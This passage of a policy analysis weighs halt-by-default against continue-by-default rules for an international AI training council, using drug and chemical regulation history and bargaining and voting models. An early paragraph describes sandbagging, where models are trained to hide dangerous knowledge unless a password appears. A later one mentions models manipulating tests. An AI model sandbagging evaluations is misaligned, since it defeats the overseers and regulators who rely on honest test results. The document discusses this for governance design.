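Halt-by-default gives a developer with no results a reason to run tests, but it doesn't stop the developer from seeing the results before deciding whether to report them. The obvious remedy is for developers to register each test before they run it and report every result. It also helps if the council knows which tests the developer could have run. Otherwise, it can't tell whether "we haven't tested that" is true or hides a bad result, so it can infer less when a result is missing.

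A model can also do badly in tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide their knowledge of dangerous subjects unless the prompt contained a password, while performing normally on other tests. A developer could do this deliberately, or a model might learn to do it without the developer's knowledge. In either case, the condition that the seller can't lie no longer holds, even when the technical body runs the tests itself.

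Developers have a reason to cheat in this way under both defaults, because a low score helps them. The reason is stronger under halt-by-default, where they need a good result to resume training, than under continue-by-default, where they may not need any result. Under halt-by-default, the problem would therefore become manipulated evidence rather than missing evidence. That is probably an improvement, because testers with full access to a model can train it further on the dangerous tasks and see whether hidden abilities appear, but they cannot test a model they never receive. The technical body would need that access, and the time and skill to use it.

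A penalty default also pressures only one side to disclose what it knows. A rival state with evidence that the model is safe, perhaps from testing a similar model of its own, would lose nothing by withholding it if its own developers could carry on.

### New drugs after 1962

The United States has twice replaced a form of continue-by-default with a form of halt-by-default, first for medicines. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Since 1962, it has needed the FDA's approval.

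The old rule gave the FDA a reason to delay, and the agency's most famous refusal was a series of delays. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. She was still doing so when doctors abroad identified the harm. Because reviewers could restart the clock, the 60-day rule worked much like a requirement for approval. Grabowski and Vernon report in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that reviews in the late 1950s took seven months on average, more than three times the period in the law.

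New drugs became much rarer after 1962. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman counted an average of 42 drugs a year with a new active ingredient from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, and he blamed the law for the drop. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile in a libertarian magazine, he concluded that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug and that the sickness and death from missing drugs cost $300 million to $400 million a year more than the law saved. A second Reason article reports his evidence that the law added at least two years to development.

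Companies also produced much more evidence, because the 1962 law required controlled studies showing that a drug worked. The effect on errors is less clear. Peltzman found that the share of ineffective drugs had not fallen, but he inferred this from how well new drugs kept their sales once doctors had used them, which assumes that doctors can tell whether a drug works. The FDA later reviewed drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, when companies had to show only that a drug was safe. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. That suggests the old law had let through many bad drugs, though more of them were useless than dangerous.

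McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) criticized Peltzman's study in a published comment, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. A 1977 essay in *Regulation*, now a Cato Institute magazine, said policymakers gave such evaluations an "exceedingly chilly reception". One good reason for doubt is that the 1962 law changed more than the default. It also required proof of effectiveness and, as Grabowski and Vernon point out, added other controls on drug companies. Thalidomide must also have made companies and reviewers more careful. Drug research became less productive in Britain too, where controls were looser, though the American decline was steeper.

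The new default probably caused less of the slowdown than the new requirement to prove that drugs work, since reviewers were already ignoring the 60-day limit. The default also might not have stopped thalidomide. The libertarian Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who believe the drug would have passed under the 1962 rules.

Later experience shows that a regulator can move faster without changing the default. *Peltzman Revisited* finds large net benefits from the faster entry of generic drugs after Congress in 2017 renewed the fees that pay for their review, and from the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Companies still needed approval in both cases.

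### New chemicals after 2016

The second change is a better test because auditors measured what happened. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and could start 90 days later unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted. Since June 2016, the company has had to wait until the EPA makes a formal determination about the risk.

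Under the old rule, EPA made formal determinations on about 20% of submissions and dropped the other 80% from review, which left companies free to sell those chemicals, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments* reports that about 10% of the 32,000 notices received up to September 2004 led to restrictions, further testing or withdrawal by the company. In 2005 the agency estimated that only about 15% of notices contained any health or safety test data. Companies had little reason to do tests that the law didn't require and that might have given EPA grounds to act.

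The new rule made reviews far slower. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the reviews that the EPA completed from 2017 to 2022. According to its report *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), the EPA typically finished fewer than 10% within the 90 days. Depending on the year, between 53% and 90% took more than 180 days. One in ten notices that arrived in 2018 was still waiting in May 2022.

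The EPA does not accept that it missed its deadlines. The rules let a company "voluntarily" suspend the 90-day clock, and the agency obtained suspensions in almost every case. A company that refused would presumably have risked an unfavourable decision, so its consent meant little. In the drug case, the reviewer restarted the clock to keep a product off the market, whereas here the applicant agreed to stop the clock because it could not sell anything without an answer. If an AI agreement let the parties suspend its deadline for rulings, it could have no working deadline under either default.

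The effect on evidence was mixed. The EPA told GAO that missing or late information often forced it to redo its risk assessments, sometimes several times for one chemical, which added months. Companies did supply more information when the agency held out for it, as the theory of penalty defaults predicts, but many did not supply it at the start, partly because the EPA had not updated its rules on what a notice should contain. A developer that doesn't know what evidence would satisfy the council can't supply it promptly, however much it loses by staying silent.

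At the same time, the share of submitted chemicals needing a determination rose fivefold, while the programme's budget stayed about the same for six years. In June 2022 the new chemicals division had only two human health assessors, and the EPA estimated that it had half the resources it needed. A lack of reviewers could explain most of the delay, but the shortage is still partly an effect of the default, because a regulator that can let 80% of cases go without a decision needs far fewer staff than one that must decide them all. The technical body for an AI agreement would have the same problem if every run needed its approval.

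Companies also submitted fewer chemicals. According to the EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*, the agency received 589 notices in the 2015 fiscal year. The American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress* (2023), published by the industry's trade association, reports about 28 a month, or 336 a year, for 2017 and 2018. The fee rose from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018, and submissions in 2019 fell to about half the previous year's. In the 2024 fiscal year there were 192, according to the GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). The fee increase can't explain the first fall, which came before it, but slower reviews might.

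Nobody has shown whether the new default reduced errors. GAO examined deadlines and staffing but did not count the harmful chemicals the agency stopped or the harmless ones it delayed. Industry representatives told the auditors that new chemicals are usually safer than the ones they replace, so a slow review prolongs exposure to the older product. An environmental group replied that companies could send complete information at the start, and that speed was the wrong measure for a law meant to ensure a thorough assessment.

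The delays also helped competitors. GAO interviewed 19 companies that had submitted notices. Sixteen said they had experienced delays, and six said slow reviews gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. The sample was too small to represent the industry, and companies waiting for a decision have a reason to complain, but one would expect halt-by-default to produce this advantage.

Ten years after the change, Congress is considering how to speed up the reviews. Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026) reports that a House draft would also narrow the health and environmental concerns the EPA may raise. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) considered a draft that would match the length of a review to the chemical's risk and ask companies for better evidence at the start. The Senate draft would more directly address the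 causes the auditors found.

These reviews were slow even though nobody with a vote gained from the delay. The makers of existing chemicals have no seat at the EPA and can't call for another round of tests. An AI council would probably include the developer's rivals. Under halt-by-default, its procedure could be slow for the same reasons as the EPA's, and slower still if those rivals chose to stall.

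## How does each default shift power between leading and lagging AI states?

If the leading state expects a deadlock to halt its developer's training for months, it will make concessions to its rival to avoid the halt, and the two sides may settle before the council votes. The default therefore affects the terms of an agreement even when the council never deadlocks.

### Bargaining in the shadow of the default

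A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if negotiations fail. In a wage dispute, for example, a union with a large strike fund can expect a better offer than one with an empty fund, even if neither strikes. On an AI council, the default sets both states' disagreement payoffs because it determines what each state gets during a deadlock.

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) sets out conditions that a reasonable settlement of this kind of bargain should meet, such as wasting nothing and treating equally placed parties equally. Only one settlement meets them all, and it maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If the parties can divide the total value of a deal however they like, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the value left after both disagreement payoffs are subtracted.

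As an invented example, suppose a deal between the leading and lagging states is worth 10 units in total. Under continue-by-default, a deadlock gives the leading state 6 units, because its developers stay ahead, and the lagging state 2. A deal therefore creates 2 more units than a deadlock. The states split this gain equally, so the leading state gets 7 and the lagging state gets 3.

Under halt-by-default, a deadlock gives the leading state 1 unit, because its best run has stopped, and the lagging state 3, because its developers are catching up. A deal creates 6 more units than a deadlock, and the states settle at 4 for the leading state and 6 for the lagging one. Changing the default has moved 3 units from the leading state to the lagging one, even though no deadlock occurred.

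If the deal is worth *S*, and the disagreement payoffs are *a* for the leading state and *b* for the lagging state, the leading state gets:

(*S* + *a* − *b*) / 2

The split depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*, so a default that hurts both states equally leaves it unchanged. A state gains bargaining power when the default hurts the other state more.

When the default is painful, states can also make larger mistakes about their positions and still reach a deal. Suppose that under continue-by-default the leading state overrates its position and expects 7 from a deadlock, while the lagging state expects 4. Together they expect 11, but a deal has only 10 to divide, so the council deadlocks. With the invented payoffs, this happens when the two states' combined overestimates exceed 2 units under continue-by-default, compared with 6 under halt-by-default.

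The formula assumes that the two states are equally strong bargainers and that neither has the advantage of being the only proposer. It also depends on using the right disagreement payoffs. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986) that, when the parties settle to avoid delay, these are the payoffs each side gets while the argument goes on. Here they are the payoffs under the default, which applies while the council is deadlocked. The payoff from leaving the agreement for good matters only if it is better than the settlement.

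### Would the leading state sign?

Without an agreement, states can train freely, so the payoffs are probably close to 6 for the leading state and 2 for the lagging one. A leading state that expects 4 under halt-by-default would do better not to join.

The lagging state could pay the leading state to join. Halt-by-default raises the lagging state's payoff from 2 to 6, so it could pay up to 4 units, and the leading state needs at least 2. A payment of 3 would split the gain from signing evenly and return the leading state to 7 and the lagging state to 3. If the lagging state can pay in full, the choice of default no longer affects who gets what, and the states can choose it on other grounds.

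The United States and China already negotiate several subjects at once. Their November 2026 summit in Shenzhen covered roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions and Chinese purchases of American farm goods, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But a government can later withdraw a tariff concession, while the leading state can't recover the months its developers lost in a halt, so it would probably want compensation that is just as hard to reverse.

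### Which training stops

The payoffs of 1 and 3 assume that a halt falls on the leading state. This assumption is right if a halt finding stops only the run that reached the trigger, because the leading state's developers will usually reach it first. Lagging developers can keep training until their own models reach the trigger, so a halt as long as the lead would eliminate the lead.

The lagging state also benefits by learning from the first case which tests the council asks for and which evidence persuades it. Its developers can prepare that evidence before they reach the trigger, so their own halt may be much shorter.

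A halt finding could instead stop all training above a certain level in every member state. If nothing else changes, this freezes the lead, and the leading state does better from a deadlock than the lagging state. The table compares these cases, again with invented payoffs and a deal worth 10.

| What happens in a deadlock | Leading state's disagreement payoff | Lagging state's disagreement payoff | They settle at |
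|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues and the lead holds | 6 | 2 | 7 and 3 |
| Training continues and the lagging state overtakes | 3 | 5 | 4 and 6 |
| Only the run that reached the trigger stops | 1 | 3 | 4 and 6 |
| All frontier training stops and the lead is frozen | 3 | 1 | 6 and 4 |

A leading state that is confident of its lead loses 3 units if the agreement switches to a narrow halt-by-default, but only 1 if the halt covers everyone. If it expects its rival to overtake it, it gains 2 from a general halt, so it might ask for halt-by-default. The lagging state would welcome a narrow halt, but a general one would keep it in second place.

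### How long is the American lead?

Finke cites a 2026 estimate that the United States leads China by seven months. Scher and colleagues reached a similar figure in November 2025, estimating that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

Some American companies are already giving up part of this lead. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, December 2026) describes two restraints that Anthropic has placed on itself. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. If Chinese developers gained a day for every day that Anthropic waited, the 14 days would shorten a seven-month lead by 7% and the six weeks would shorten it by 20%. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would shorten it by 28%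 to 42%. These are upper limits, since a company can use the time to prepare.

A lead of a given number of months also matters more when models improve faster. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If the pace doubles, a seven-month lead and a seven-month halt each cover twice as much progress.

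The United States leads China by much more in chips than in models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would reach 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that compute was the only important resource in which China meaningfully lagged, and that China was investing heavily in energy and talent.

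According to The Decoder, Anthropic attributes the smaller gap in models to Chinese developers smuggling chips, renting American computing power in foreign data centres and copying what American models produce. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and has lobbied for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. Better training methods could also account for part of the difference.

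### Can a general halt freeze a lead?

A lead can shrink even if every member obeys the halt, because better data and algorithms keep improving models below any cap on computing power. A cap also makes the leading state's advantage in chips worth very little if both states can do the largest permitted run, as they can under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, without a cap, ten times as much computing power would make up for about two years of inferior methods.

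Companies in both countries have already trained strong models at only a few times that scale. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴. Under the cap, the state with the better algorithms would lead, and that might not be the current leader. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into algorithms partly for this reason. But secret research would be much harder to find than a hall full of chips, and inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

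During a halt, a developer can also train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, because this doesn't require a very large training run. Distillation probably does more to help a lagging developer catch up than overtake, because the model it copies has stopped improving.

Chips could instead widen the gap by the time training restarts, if American companies keep buying them during the halt while export controls keep them from Chinese companies. The Commerce Department tightened its controls in November 2026, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy with a licence. He added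 that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while building up their own supply, which he thought was probably many years behind.

The rules on chips and research could therefore affect which state gains from a halt as much as the default itself does. A halt by default would tend to preserve the American lead if export controls stayed in place and research into algorithms were banned, but would tend to erode it if neither restriction applied.

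### Races that resume after a halt

A smaller lead can also make the race more dangerous when training resumes. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team wins safely. Enmity measures how much a team hates losing to its rival.

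Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities. The highest safety level that the leading team can choose without tempting its rival to cut corners and overtake is:

gap in capability / enmity

If the gap is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, the leading team can be 50% safe. The lagging team would have to cut its safety to just under 10% to win, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.1. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.1 to it (a 50% chance of the 0.2 it gets from a rival's safe win), so the lagging team has no reason to overtake.

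If a halt reduces the gap to 0.2, the leading team can be only 25% safe, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. The bargaining example leaves out this added risk from halt-by-default, which the lagging state also faces. But halving enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 would let the leading team be 50% safe again, so an agreement that made the two governments less hostile could offset the effect.

States can make the same trade between safety and speed as teams do, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study it in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The formula above assumes a single winner takes everything, and it leaves out much that matters to states, including the safety research that developers could do during a halt.

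### What Washington and Beijing have said

American officials have mostly talked about staying ahead. President Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). AsiaOne reported that Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

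The administration does want some cooperation. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two countries expected to exchange ways of testing models before release and to set up the incident channel they had agreed on in September. At the summit, the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", BigGo Finance reported, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions.

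None of these steps would stop a training run. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain what would happen after an alert. If an alert triggers no further step, training goes on, which in practice is continue-by-default. That fits the example's prediction for a leading state confident of its lead.

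China's position is harder to match to the example. A lagging state should like a slowdown by the leading one, yet Chinese officials attacked Amodei's September proposal. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

The rest of Amodei's proposal explains much of this reaction. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead. In the table's terms, Beijing faced a slowdown that would freeze or extend the American lead, not a halt on American runs alone.

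Xi Jinping's calls for AI to remain under human control are compatible with either default. Pairing halt-by-default with looser chip controls would probably make it more attractive to Beijing and less attractive to Washington.

### What the companies have said

American company leaders want to slow down without falling behind. Amodei's September essay defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe, not as halting training, and he thought the United States could do this without losing its lead. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping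 its export controls.

These views support a short halt that ends on a set date and a default that preserves the lead. They are hard to reconcile with a default of an open-ended halt that an authoritarian government could prolong with its veto.

ABC News reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI slowed his company's development in September and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. That is a reason for a company to stop on its own, but it doesn't show whether he would let a council with Chinese members decide when to start again.

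Anthropic earlier proposed an explicitly collective pause. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, frontier laboratories in several countries would pause at the same time, with effective verification, and the plan would need both the United States and China. This is the general halt in the table's last row. The analysis also presents the proposal as part of Anthropic's long-term effort to position itself with the US government, so even a symmetrical halt may look partisan in China when an American company proposes it.

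Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that governments negotiate "when to brake" instead of trying to agree on a speed. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does without human help, or increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. Developers would slow or pause specified work when the signs showed that danger was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up.

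Wagman's plan resembles a capability trigger with an early warning. It would still need a default, because two governments could disagree about whether attempts to manipulate tests had become "increasingly sophisticated". She writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. This is her main condition, and it applies to either default.

### What could persuade a leading state

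A leading state might accept halt-by-default if it thought a race was dangerous enough. In the example, having no agreement is worth 6 to the leading state. If it thinks an unrestricted race has a probability *p* of ending in a disaster worth 0, that value falls to 6 × (1 − *p*). If the agreement removes the danger completely, the payoff of 4 under halt-by-default is better once *p* is above one in three. Below that probability, the lagging state would have to compensate the leading state.

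Fear of disaster also makes the default matter less to the split. Under continue-by-default, a 50% chance of disaster lowers the disagreement payoffs from 6 for the leading state and 2 for the lagging state to 3 and 1, and the states settle at 6 and 4 instead of 7 and 3. The leading state then loses 2 units, rather than 3, from a switch to a narrow halt-by-default.

The two governments would have to share this fear, or at least know about each other's. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also professed AI's value for global competition, which makes it very hard for them to act aggressively together. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments before their autumn talks to share their concerns about losing control of AI models and to start discussing how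 to moderate the pace. Such talks could matter for the default even without a treaty, because each government would learn how much the other feared a disaster.

Doubt about who will lead in future could have a similar effect. An agreement may last for decades, and today's leading state might be behind when the council first deadlocks. In the example, a state that expects to lead with probability *q* gets an average of 3 + 4*q* from continue-by-default and 6 − 2*q* from a narrow halt-by-default. These are equal when *q* is one half, so a state that expects to lead with a lower probability should prefer halt-by-default, whatever its position today.

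Amodei has warned that Chinese companies may eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News. Policymakers who find this plausible have some reason to want a rule that protects a lagging state, but they may instead try harder to keep the lead. Anthropic takes the second approach in a 2026 policy paper, which argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is not to squander the advantage they already have.

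The leading state could also insist on a general halt, and on inspections to check whether its rival has stopped. In the example, this raises its settlement from 4 to 6, the same as its payoff with no agreement. It would then need only a small further benefit to sign, such as a modest reduction in risk. The lagging state would still get 4, twice what it gets without an agreement. On these numbers, it would be easier to get both states to accept a general halt by default than a narrow one with no payment.

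Finke expects the incentives to sign to depend sensitively on the size of the gap. With a larger gap, he thinks, the states could choose conditions for lifting limits that track the real danger more closely, even if those conditions are harder to verify. With a small gap, the leading state would probably want a condition that is hard to dispute, such as a fixed date, because it could lose its lead during even a short dispute.

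### States outside the agreement

A halt binds only the states that have signed, so other states can catch up with both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement between those two without global enforcement would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. Until then, both members would lose ground to an outsider during a deadlock under halt-by-default, but not under continue-by-default.

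The outsider would first need chips and a data centre. Finke imagines a lagging non-member that buys enough chips for the largest run the agreement allows. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre would take 12 months. An outsider with the chips could therefore be ready to train before a council resolved a long deadlock, but it would still need researchers who could match the leading companies' methods.

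An outsider's progress during a deadlock weakens the bargaining position of whichever member it hurts more. By the formula, if it hurts the leading state by one unit more than the lagging state, the leading state's share of any deal falls by half a unit. A lagging member that was friendly with the outsider, or could use its models, would lose less from that progress and might not try very hard to stop it.

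Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions where those offers failed. This seems plausible for states that depend on American or Chinese chips. It is less certain during a deadlock, when the two leading members disagree and each may want outside states' support.

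An outsider could also help a member evade the halt. Chinese companies already rent computing power in other countries, and a halt that covered only data centres in member states would let any company keep training abroad. Drafters would need to apply the halt to members' companies wherever they train, and bar cloud providers in member states from running such training for foreign customers.

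## Will states declare a halt that is hard to lift?

A halt with no end date stays in force until the council agrees to lift it, so the vote that starts it also sets the default for every later vote. Economists call this kind of default an endogenous status quo. A state that wants a halt today may vote against one because it expects to want training to resume before the others do. This can't happen in Romer and Rosenthal's model, because its voters decide only once.

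### Two states and two periods

Suppose states A and B form a council that decides by consensus. A favours a halt when the estimated danger is above 10%, and B favours one when it is above 30%. The estimate is 35% now, so both want a halt. They expect safety research to lower the estimate to 20% in the next period, when A would still want a halt but B wouldn't.

Suppose each state gains 1 unit from a period of halt for every five percentage points the estimate is above its threshold, and loses 1 unit for every five points below. At an estimate of 35%, A gains 5 and B gains 1. At 20%, A gains 2 and B loses 2.

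| First decision | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 0 | 0 |
| Halt that stays until both states lift it | 5 + 2 = 7 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Halt that expires after the first period | 5 | 1 |

If the halt has no end date, A can refuse to lift it in the second period, which would leave B with a loss of 1 overall. B therefore votes no, and training continues although both states want it to stop. If the halt expires automatically, B votes yes, because it can let the halt lapse. A would prefer an open-ended halt, but B won't agree to one, so A does better with expiry. A could promise to lift the halt later, but it would then have a reason to break the promise.

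B fears a later disagreement. If the estimate stayed at 35%, both states would want a halt in the second period, and the earlier vote would not hurt B. In this example, B votes for an open-ended halt if it thinks the estimate is less than 50% likely to fall to 20%. A government that expected the danger only to grow would have little reason to object to an open-ended halt.

B is more reluctant to vote for a halt when more periods of dispute lie ahead. With one later period, B needs to gain more than 2 today, so it votes for a halt only if the estimate is above 40%. With five later periods, the estimate must be above 80%.

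A has the same problem once a halt is in force. If the estimate fell to 5%, A would gain 1 by letting training resume for a period. But if the estimate then rose to 20%, B would refuse a new halt and A would lose 2. A might therefore keep a halt that neither state wanted.

### Disagreement that feeds on itself

Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, analyse this problem over many periods. Two parties, whose preferences change with circumstances, choose between two policies, and the last policy stays in place until both agree to replace it. The parties disagree more often than they would under a fixed default, and under certain conditions they never agree. This can happen even when their preferences are very similar, if they care enough about the future.

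An earlier version, Dziuda and Loeper (2011), gives a numerical example in which both parties on average prefer the same policy, though one only slightly. Their interests conflict 34% of the time, but they vote on opposite sides 77% of the time. If that party instead leans slightly the other way, the figures are 43% and 92%. The gap is so large because each party's caution reinforces the other's. A party that expects its opponent to block changes expects the default to last longer, so it defends its preferred default more firmly.

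The distortion disappears under simple majority rule. If the council's seven members are ranked from most to least cautious and a decision takes four votes, the fourth member decides both whether to start a halt and whether to lift it. Because that member can always reverse the decision, it can vote on current evidence. If a decision takes five votes, starting a halt needs the fifth member's support, but lifting it needs the support of the third, which is more cautious. The fifth member is then in the same position as B.

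Drafters who worry most about missed dangers might want a halt to be easy to start and hard to lift. Dziuda and Loeper show that this can backfire. In their example, two of three voters can adopt a policy, but abandoning it takes all three. Under simple majority rule, the rival policy would be in force 69% of the time. The special rule would reduce this to 55% if voters thought only about the present, but because they look ahead, it rises to 99.96%. If the protected policy were a halt, training would almost never stop. The size of the effect depends on the numbers chosen for the example.

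These results assume that the parties can't pay each other. In the two-state example, A gains 7 from an open-ended halt and B loses 1, so a payment of 2 from A to B would leave both better off. B would need a payment that A could not later take back, as would a leading state that wants compensation for joining.

### Why an expiry date helps

Dziuda and Loeper favour automatic sunset clauses because these stop today's decision from setting tomorrow's default, so a party gains nothing by voting against the policy it wants now. They find that a suitably chosen fixed default makes the parties at least as well off in total, although that default may need to change with circumstances. Such clauses can work in practice. Britain's income tax, for example, lapses each year unless Parliament renews it.

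The expiry clause has to apply to every halt automatically, because if the council had to agree on a date each time, its members could argue about the date instead of the halt. An expiry date may also win less support than the theory implies. Underhill and Ayres (2022) found in a survey that adding a sunset clause to a law did not raise support for it overall. It made liberals more favourable to conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more favourable to liberal ones. This is a weak test of the theory because the participants had no veto to protect, but it suggests that a government could not count on an expiry date to win over a sceptical public.

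The argument for a fixed default applies equally to halting and continuing. A council could make halting the fixed default and give developers training permits that expire. A could then allow training when the estimate was 5% without worrying about how to stop it later. Which default is better for the two states together depends on how much each gains or loses when they disagree. At 20%, A gains as much from a halt as B loses. At 25%, A gains 3 and B loses 1, so halting would be the better default if most disputes arose at that estimate.

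A default that is best for the two states together may still be bad for one of them. Dziuda and Loeper suggest that negotiations over the default could themselves deadlock for this reason.

### Choosing a worse halt because it is easier to lift

States that can't agree on an expiry date might instead choose a measure that both will later want to drop. Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2019) show in *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments* that this can explain why governments adopt policies that are worse for everyone than an available alternative.

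Suppose the two states could declare a clumsy halt that also stopped medical AI and safety tests. Stopping these too would lower A's payoff by 3 per period and B's by 0.4. At 35%, A would still gain 2 from the clumsy halt and B would gain 0.6. At 20%, A would lose 1, so it would prefer no halt.

If B writes the later proposal, it would propose ending the halt, and A would accept. If A writes it, it would propose replacing the halt with an ordinary one, and B would accept because it would lose 2 instead of 2.4. B therefore votes for the clumsy halt today if it expects to write the later proposal at least 70% of the time. In this way, a council might pass a blunt halt on all large training runs after rejecting a well-aimed one.

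Austen-Smith and colleagues apply the argument to American climate policy. Economists generally prefer a carbon tax to detailed regulation, but Republicans blocked market-based measures under President Obama, whose administration then regulated power plants directly. The next administration began repealing those rules. The conservative commentator Jim Manzi warned in 2008 that a carbon tax would probably be "a one-way door". This fits the theory, though Republicans had other reasons to oppose a new tax.

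The model predicts that parties will choose inefficient measures most often when their views differ moderately and circumstances change quickly. Parties with similar views can agree on when to lift an efficient measure, while parties with very different views find even an inefficient one hard to lift. The condition about rapid change fits AI well.

In the two-state example, both states do better with an ordinary halt that expires. But a supplementary example in the working paper by Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2018) shows that parties may still choose the inefficient measure even when they can add a sunset clause. The more cautious party may prefer an inefficient measure that lasts to an efficient one that expires, because the inefficient one strengthens its position in the next negotiation. This is another reason to make expiry automatic.

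The parties would not need either device if they could sign a contract that specified what to do in all circumstances. Austen-Smith and colleagues point out that such contracts are rare in politics, partly because no independent body can verify which circumstances apply. A technical body could help an AI council verify them, but only if both states accepted its estimate of the danger.

### What a cautious state loses when a halt expires

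Under continue-by-default, an expiry date on a halt gives power back to whoever wants training to resume. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) makes a similar point about government budgets. It compares programmes such as Medicare, which continue until Congress changes them, with programmes that need new funding each year. The lasting programmes lead to more spending on public goods. Both political parties can also expect to be better off under lasting programmes if the parties are patient, power changes hands often and their views are not too far apart.

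Andrews (2014), writing for Stanford's business school, explains that opponents of an annual programme can hold out for no spending, because that is what happens if nobody agrees, while opponents of a lasting programme have to offer its supporters something they prefer to the current programme. Likewise, a state that wanted to end an open-ended halt would have to propose an alternative, perhaps a partial limit with stronger inspections. If the halt were about to expire, the state could wait.

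Expiry could also hurt A when both states still wanted the halt. Suppose the estimate stays at 35% and the halt comes up for renewal. Renewal is worth 5 to A and 1 to B, and both get nothing if the halt lapses. By the bargaining formula for equally strong parties, each should end up with 3, so A has to give B concessions worth 2. Under an open-ended halt, A would have kept all 5. If the halt came up for renewal every 90 days, B could ask for concessions four times a year.

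Even a short lapse could do permanent harm. A developer that had paused a training run ten days short of completion could finish the model during a two-week gap between halts, and the model would still exist after the halt was renewed.

The UN sanctions on North Korea show how much an expiry date can matter. The sanctions have no end date, so a veto cannot lift them, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate each year. In March 2024, 13 of the Security Council's 15 members voted to renew the mandate, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. The panel closed at the end of April.

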